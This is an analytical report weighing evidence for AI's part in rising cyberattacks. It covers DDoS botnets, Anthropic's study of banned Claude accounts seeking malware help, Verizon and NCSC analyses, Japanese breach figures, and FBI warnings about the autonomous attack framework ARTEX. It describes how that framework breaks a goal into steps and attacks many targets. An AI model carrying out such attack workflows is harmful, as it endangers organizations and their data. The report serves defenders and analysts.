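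None of Cloudflare's DDoS reports from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026 attributes a flood to generative AI. AI companies appear in the reports as victims. In September 2025, for example, HTTP attack traffic against a sample of generative AI services rose by as much as 347% in a month. The Justice Department's announcement and Synthient's investigation don't mention attackers using AI either.

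The most direct claim from 2026 comes from Netscout, which said that defenders need more bandwidth to keep up with "AI-coordinated botnets" (Kerner, 2026, *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*). Netscout was expanding its protection service to 33 Tbps at the time, so it had a commercial reason to stress the threat.

Traffic alone can't prove such coordination. Aisuru changed its methods during its 2025 attacks, targeting single addresses in some cases and whole ranges in others. Cloudflare took this as a sign that the operators were adjusting the settings, but a script could also adjust them. The new version of Kimwolf sends web requests that are hard for automated defences to distinguish from those of real visitors, but Synthient had already found an earlier version doing this with existing code libraries that imitate browsers.

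AI could plausibly make a difference by giving botnets more devices to infect. Botnets compete for a limited number of vulnerable machines, and AI agents can already find unknown flaws in other kinds of software. An operator who used them on routers and cameras could take over devices that no rival had. Kimwolf's growth didn't depend on finding unknown flaws, though. Its operators found a clever way into home networks, but many of the boxes they reached there had no password.

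Cloudflare also argues that floods of this size were "once the sole province of nation-states" and are now within reach of mid-tier attackers, but it doesn't name a state that launched one. The suspects in the Kimwolf case are individuals, not a government. Krebs on Security identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator, and its sources say the other prime suspect is a 15-year-old in Germany. Their youth doesn't show that they lacked skill, but if the suspicions are correct, a small group could run a record-setting botnet without known help from AI.

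### Automatic filters and separate services

Cloudflare advises organizations to automate their DDoS defences, and the short duration of most attacks strongly supports this advice. In the third quarter of 2026, 96% of network-layer attacks ended within ten minutes, and Aisuru's largest bursts stayed at their peak for only 30 to 70 seconds. Many older services start filtering only after someone notices an attack and redirects the traffic to a "scrubbing centre", which removes the attack traffic and passes on the rest. By then, most attacks are over. An always-on filter examines all traffic and can start blocking within seconds.

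These durations come from attacks that Cloudflare stopped. An attacker who sees that the target is still online may give up early, so an unprotected site might face a longer flood. Some attacks last long enough for people to help with the defense, such as the longest Mirai attack of the quarter, which ran for almost 50 hours. Cloudflare says recovery from even a short attack can take hours or days, which is plausible, but it gives no measurements.

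Filtering also has to happen before traffic reaches the target's connection, in a network with capacity to spare, because a firewall on the target's premises can't help once that connection is full. Cloudflare's network spans more than 330 cities and has 500 Tbps of capacity, about 16 times the size of the record flood. Very few organizations could build anything similar, so most have to rely on a specialist or their internet provider. Cloudflare sells this protection, but it gives all customers, including those on free plans, a basic version with no traffic limit.

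Depending on one provider also carries a risk. On 18 November 2025 a configuration error caused a three-hour outage at Cloudflare, according to IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure*. Staff at first suspected an attack by Aisuru. The outage lasted about 300 times as long as the record flood, so an organization that must stay online needs a way to keep running when its provider fails.

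Some useful defenses depend less on buying a product. Cloudflare's December brief recommends accepting only the kinds of traffic a service expects. For example, if a web server doesn't need most UDP traffic, its operator can ask the provider to drop that traffic. This works better than blocking IP addresses, because 74% of the addresses in an early analysis of Aisuru were active for two days or less.

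Cloudflare also recommends keeping supporting services separate, with their own domain names, internet addresses and, where feasible, network identity in the internet's routing system. The threat report doesn't explain how this helps, but it follows from how the attacks work. Some of Aisuru's floods covered a whole block of neighbouring addresses, so a help desk in the same block as the main shop would go down with it. Floods against DNS servers, which made up 40% of network-layer attacks in the second quarter of 2026, can make every service under a domain unreachable. Customers could still find out what was happening from a status page on a separate domain with separate DNS servers.

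Separating services works only if the underlying equipment is separate too, because two services with different addresses will still fail together if they share one connection. Most small companies can't manage a separate network identity, but a second domain and a different hosting provider are cheap.

None of these defences reduces the number of hijacked devices. Cloudflare gives internet providers a free list of attacking addresses in their networks, and more than 800 networks have signed up. Proxy companies can refuse requests aimed at devices inside the home, as IPIDEA now does. Synthient advises owners of infected TV boxes to wipe or destroy them, but owners have little reason to suspect a box that still plays television.

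## What other evidence says about AI's part in the rise of attacks

The most direct evidence of how attackers use AI comes from AI companies' records. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues summarized what each user had done and matched the actions to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. ATT&CK lists 14 "tactics", or attackers' aims, such as initial access or lateral movement, and the "techniques" for achieving each one. The 13,873 recorded actions, about 17 per account, covered all 14 tactics.

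| What the user sought help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Building tools, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Bypassing or disabling security software | 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of this work is preparation. Moving laterally through a network, gaining higher permissions, extracting data and doing damage together made up only 8.7% of the recorded actions. Under the measure of effectiveness, writing a tool is mostly a one-time effort because the attacker can reuse it, while finding a way through a company's network takes new effort for each target. So Claude seems to have helped most of these attackers with the kind of effort that matters less in a large campaign.

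It isn't clear why so few wanted help with lateral movement. The others may have already had good tools for it, never gotten into a network, or lost their accounts before they could ask.

The study covered only banned Claude users, so all 832 accounts had used AI. The 69% is a share of those accounts and does not measure how many attackers, or how much malware, depend on AI. Guru and colleagues also selected accounts with enough detail to map, which probably favours heavy users. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. They think that range might have pointed to a well-resourced operation five years ago, but asking a model about 16 techniques is much easier than carrying them out.

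The pattern changed little over the year. In the second half, requests to build tools fell by 12% and requests about phishing fell by 8.6%. Requests for help listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, and requests for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Attackers usually need these last two kinds of help only after getting into a system, so more users may have been asking for help during live attacks.

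### How Anthropic scores risk

Anthropic gives each account a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (0 to 35 points)** covers how clear the user's bad intent is, how skilled the user seems, what is known about the user from other intelligence, and attempts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (0 to 35 points)** covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the user reached it. Tools that can act automatically, such as Claude Code, score highest.
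- **Impact (0 to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's filters and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch cases in which one is missing. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user who means no harm experiments with a coding agent and produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. If this case hypothetically scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplying would give 0, while adding would give 50, slightly above the study's average of 46.8.

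That is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but it makes the score a poor measure of harm, because a user who has built working malware but never released it can still score well above zero. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Claude itself grades the users' technical skill, but removing that grade hardly changes the ranking of the accounts and leaves the top six in the same order.

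### Why the rise from 33% to 56% is hard to interpret

In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out increasingly sophisticated operations.

Almost all of this increase seems to be from low to medium risk. Verizon, which analysed most of the same data for its breach report, found that less than 1% of the accounts rated high or critical, which is at most seven accounts in the whole period. Verizon describes the score's components slightly differently, so Anthropic may have revised the score between the two publications, but the revision would have to be large to change this conclusion.

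The share of accounts above a threshold can also exaggerate a small change. If many accounts score just below the line between low and medium, a rise of a few points in the typical score will move many of them into medium. The average score for each half of the year would be more informative than the share in each category.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could also explain part of the rise. If Anthropic got better at recognizing attacks in progress, it would have banned more high-scoring users even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed. Running the same version of the detection system over the records of both periods would test this.

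Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the rise they report is in the share of riskier accounts, which could go up even if the number of attackers fell. The accounts also all come from one company, Anthropic. Attackers it bans can switch to another model, including one they run on their own machines, where no company can watch them.

The study has something more useful to offer on skill. Leaving out the skill grade, the rest of the score correlates with skill at only 0.28, which means that skill accounts for about 8% of the variation:

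0.28² ≈ 0.08

This is some of the best statistical support for Cloudflare's argument that sophistication is a poor guide to danger. Guru and colleagues also report that more low- and mid-skilled users were turning to Claude during live operations. But they measured how worrying the users' activity was, and unskilled attackers may fail more often at the same activity. To show that AI makes up for a lack of skill, researchers would need records of which break-ins succeeded.

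Lateral movement was the best single sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points. The scoring method may partly explain this link, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities they weight most heavily.

They think the main difference between high-risk and low-risk attackers is whether the attacker has built a system that lets the model run one stage after another by itself. The Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack, so a list of techniques doesn't show whether an attacker used one or asked the model 30 separate questions.

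### Verizon's calmer reading of the same accounts

Verizon's analysis of 793 attackers reaches a more reassuring conclusion, but it isn't independent evidence because Anthropic supplied the data. Guru and colleagues say they gave Verizon 11 months of data, then extended the period to 12 months for their own study. The medians are close, at 15 techniques in Verizon's report and 16 in Anthropic's, because the two studies cover largely the same people. If Anthropic's accounts are unrepresentative of attackers in general, both analyses have the same problem.

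Verizon's analysts added a measure of how unusual the techniques were. MITRE publishes a list of known malicious programs and hacking tools, with the techniques each one uses. For every technique that an attacker had sought Claude's help with, the analysts counted the known programs that already used it. A high count means the technique is common and defenders have had many chances to study it.

The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known program or none, such as tampering with the firmware that runs before a computer's operating system loads. Verizon concludes that AI has so far mainly automated and scaled up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

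This is consistent with Cloudflare's argument that AI opens familiar attacks to more people, because a method that 55 programs already use can still be new to the person asking AI about it. Verizon's analysts agree that AI is lowering the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. They also warn that "any industrialization, even of simple techniques" could widen the gap between organizations that can afford good security and those that can't.

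However, the analysts could only classify techniques that ATT&CK already lists, so a completely new kind of attack would not have shown up as rare. The measure also doesn't reflect speed or the way an agent combines ordinary steps. An attack that used only common techniques could still overwhelm a company if it took an hour instead of a week.

Verizon's own breach records do provide a separate check, and in them phishing's share stayed flat despite attackers' use of AI for it.

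Verizon's analysts warn that their assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". The worry was reasonable because their data on Claude ends in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and five months before the release of ARTEX, the free attack tool behind many of the autumn's warnings.

### Forum research and inflated statistics

Studies of criminal forums have a different bias from an AI company's records. A list of banned accounts includes only people who used AI, while a forum also includes people who tried it and gave up, or never saw the need. Even so, the two sources agree fairly well. Hughes and colleagues found on forums that AI has reinforced the existing trade in criminal services, and most users in the Claude data wanted help with kinds of tools that criminals could already buy or rent.

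Forum posts are far from a complete record, though. Sellers benefit from advertising AI features whether or not they work, and capable groups have little reason to discuss their methods in front of strangers. Google's 2026 reports are stronger evidence that attackers used AI in particular cases, including the zero-day exploit that criminals developed with it, but individual cases can't show how common such attacks are.

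A widely criticized working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security linked about 80% of ransomware attacks to attackers who used AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and MIT withdrew it in 2025.

Even with good evidence about each group, the figure would have exaggerated AI's role, because it classified attacks by who carried them out. A gang that once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note would count the same as a gang whose AI agents ran its break-ins. Researchers would have to examine each attack to say that AI was involved in 80% of them, and would need to know what AI did in each to say that it mattered.

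Verizon's web page for its 2026 report misstates one of the report's figures. The page displays "15%" above a line about attack techniques that generative AI now supports, as if the figure were a share of all techniques, but the report gives a median of 15 techniques per attacker. Cloudflare made a more serious mistake of this kind when it misread Verizon's 54% figure on ransomware victims.

### Britain's "marked rise"

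The official warnings of autumn 2026 cover the period that the Anthropic and Verizon analyses miss. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, changed its message within a few weeks.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. But experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws that companies were finding, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

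Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks were already rising. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) covers attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and that security teams originally built to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organizations in several sectors reporting incidents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies were also tracking an increase.

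The statements of 3 and 24 November are compatible if they refer to different things. Horne's warning concerned the large number of newly discovered software flaws, while the later statement concerned weaknesses that were not "new or novel", such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection to a company's data. Attackers could have been using AI to find more of these old mistakes without exploiting many new flaws. The agency may also simply have received more reports in November.

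The NCSC seems to have observed at least some of the AI use in this case. It named ARTEX as the framework receiving the most attention and listed five others, including Cairn, which attackers used against MONAI Label. Traces of such a framework are much better evidence of AI use than polished writing or a burst of traffic, because the framework needs a language model to work. But the agency didn't give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was or how many of the attacks succeeded.

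Other factors may explain at least some of the increase. The NCSC says the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so an attacker who switches to one from careful manual work will set off more alarms even if the number of break-ins stays the same. Defenders had just learned what ARTEX looks like, so they may have recognized attacks in November that they would have mistaken for ordinary scanning in August. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in total attacks, since some of these attackers would have been active anyway.

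The agency's explanation of what AI adds is close to Verizon's. It says the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run, but give a typical attacker no new capability. Cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones keep the cost down. In the formula, all of this lowers the cost of each target. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale while leaving their goals much the same.

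The agency believed that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. That is encouraging for well-run organizations, but AI has made neglect riskier, because a mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

On 1 December the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It is about the progress of the most advanced models, so it is a reason to expect more attacks but doesn't add to the evidence that attacks had increased.

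### Japan's 830 reports

The most dramatic figures come from Japan, where companies must report a breach of personal information within three to five days of discovering it. In October 2026 the Personal Information Protection Commission released preliminary statistics for the first time. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports 2,094 incidents from 1 April to 16 October, 830 of them in October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

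The number had been below 200 a month until June and then began to climb. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, or about 10 a day. The rate in early October was about five times as high:

(830 / 16) / (303 / 30) ≈ 5.1

The real number of breaches may be even higher, because the count leaves out financial and telecommunications companies. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected is less meaningful because it counts many people more than once, which is why it is about twice Japan's population.

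AI's role in the Japanese breaches is an inference. Nippon.com says that many of them "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, but doesn't say who thinks so or how many cases involved traces of such tools. Xinhua's account of the same statistics doesn't mention AI. The timing is consistent with AI involvement, since British and American agencies date the spread of AI attack frameworks to about the same months.

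A rival explanation is that a few attacks on shared suppliers produced many reports. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an MM Research Institute survey that found fewer than 10 breaches a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer and 52 in November. One of these, an attack on the customer-analysis service KARTE on 13 November, affected about 2,200 companies. A breach at a disaster-information company may have exposed staff details at 22 of Japan's 47 prefectural police forces, according to Japan Today's *More data breaches reported by prefectural police forces, companies*.

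A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If reports had continued at September's rate, there would have been about 162 in the first 16 days of October, so the surge amounts to some 668 extra reports:

830 − 16 × (303 / 30) ≈ 668

If affected companies report separately, a single breach on the scale of KARTE would match October's figure if 30% of the customers reported it. The KARTE attack came too late to explain that figure, but several smaller breaches of the same kind could account for much of it.

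MM Research Institute's survey is also consistent with this. It counted 237 breaches of all kinds in November, far fewer than the number of reports the commission received in half of October. The gap may exist because the survey counted each attack once while the commission counted each company's report, or because the survey missed breaches that companies didn't announce. But providers accounted for only about a fifth of the survey's cases, so shared suppliers are unlikely to be the full explanation.

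Companies also report an attack when they discover it, which may be some time after it happened. Once breaches were in the news every day, other companies probably checked their records and found older intrusions. The commission could test both explanations by publishing the date of each attack and grouping the reports that trace back to the same supplier.

Attackers could still have used AI agents to break into the suppliers, in which case both explanations would be right. Forensic evidence from a sample of the October cases would show how often they did.

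### The FBI warning of 5 December

The American warnings are based on more direct evidence. On 5 December the FBI announced that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence", but the term doesn't indicate how capable the tools are. The Trump administration has ordered agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

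ARTEX is again the main example. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes it as an open-source security-testing tool that attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July. The operator sets a goal, and the software breaks it into steps, runs the tools, and uses the results to choose the next step. It can do this against many targets at once. In the campaigns investigators have documented, people still picked the targets and supervised the work.

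The FBI lists signs that can help defenders recognize these attacks, and some are much stronger evidence of AI than others. Finding the word "artex" in file names, or in the label a program sends when it connects to a server, is close to direct observation. However, Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that attackers can change the label to something harmless such as "security-scan". Sudden bursts of traffic, or several new accounts within seconds, show only that the attack is automated, since an ordinary script could produce both. Quick rewriting of failed requests is stronger evidence of AI than these bursts, but weaker than the word "artex".

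The FBI didn't name any victims or give a number of incidents. A few days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations, but it didn't separate attempts from break-ins either. Like the NCSC, CISA described attackers using the same methods against the same weaknesses, but faster and against more organizations at once.

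Two company investigations of groups linked to China give a better idea of scale. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft found the group Storm-0940 using ARTEX in an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise. The group's AI agents tried to log in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organizations. In several cases the attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by the group Vapor Panda against more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of them.

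These cases are good evidence that AI agents let an attacker pursue very many targets at once. They are weaker evidence that unskilled people can do the same, since both groups may have had experienced operators. The low success rate in the Vapor Panda campaign is also what one would expect if AI mainly reduces the effort each attempt takes, because an attacker who can easily try 200 organizations doesn't need to succeed at many of them.

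ARTEX has become easy to find. Its developers' GitHub page disappeared on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 publicly reachable control panels for the tool, 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Researchers and companies' own security testers run some of these panels, so the number isn't a count of attackers. Still, the increase suggests that taking down a free tool achieves little once people have copied it.

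The autumn's outages at Microsoft and several federal agencies are much weaker evidence. Skinner notes that they came weeks before the FBI's warning, but officials attributed most of them to technical problems. The Department of Agriculture did report a security incident, but that alone doesn't show that AI was involved.

Because the attacks move so quickly, the FBI's main advice is that organizations cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and let staff review the decision afterwards. If an intruder can gain high-level access in three hours, a security team that looks at its alerts the next morning will be too late. The FBI also recommends that a person approve payments and that companies stop giving programs permanent credentials. Automatic containment will sometimes cut off an innocent employee or a working service, so it suits actions that staff can easily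 reverse.

It is harder to tell from these warnings whether total harm has risen. CISA could help by publishing how many of its "numerous" incidents were successful break-ins, and how many break-ins of all kinds it handled in the same months of 2025.
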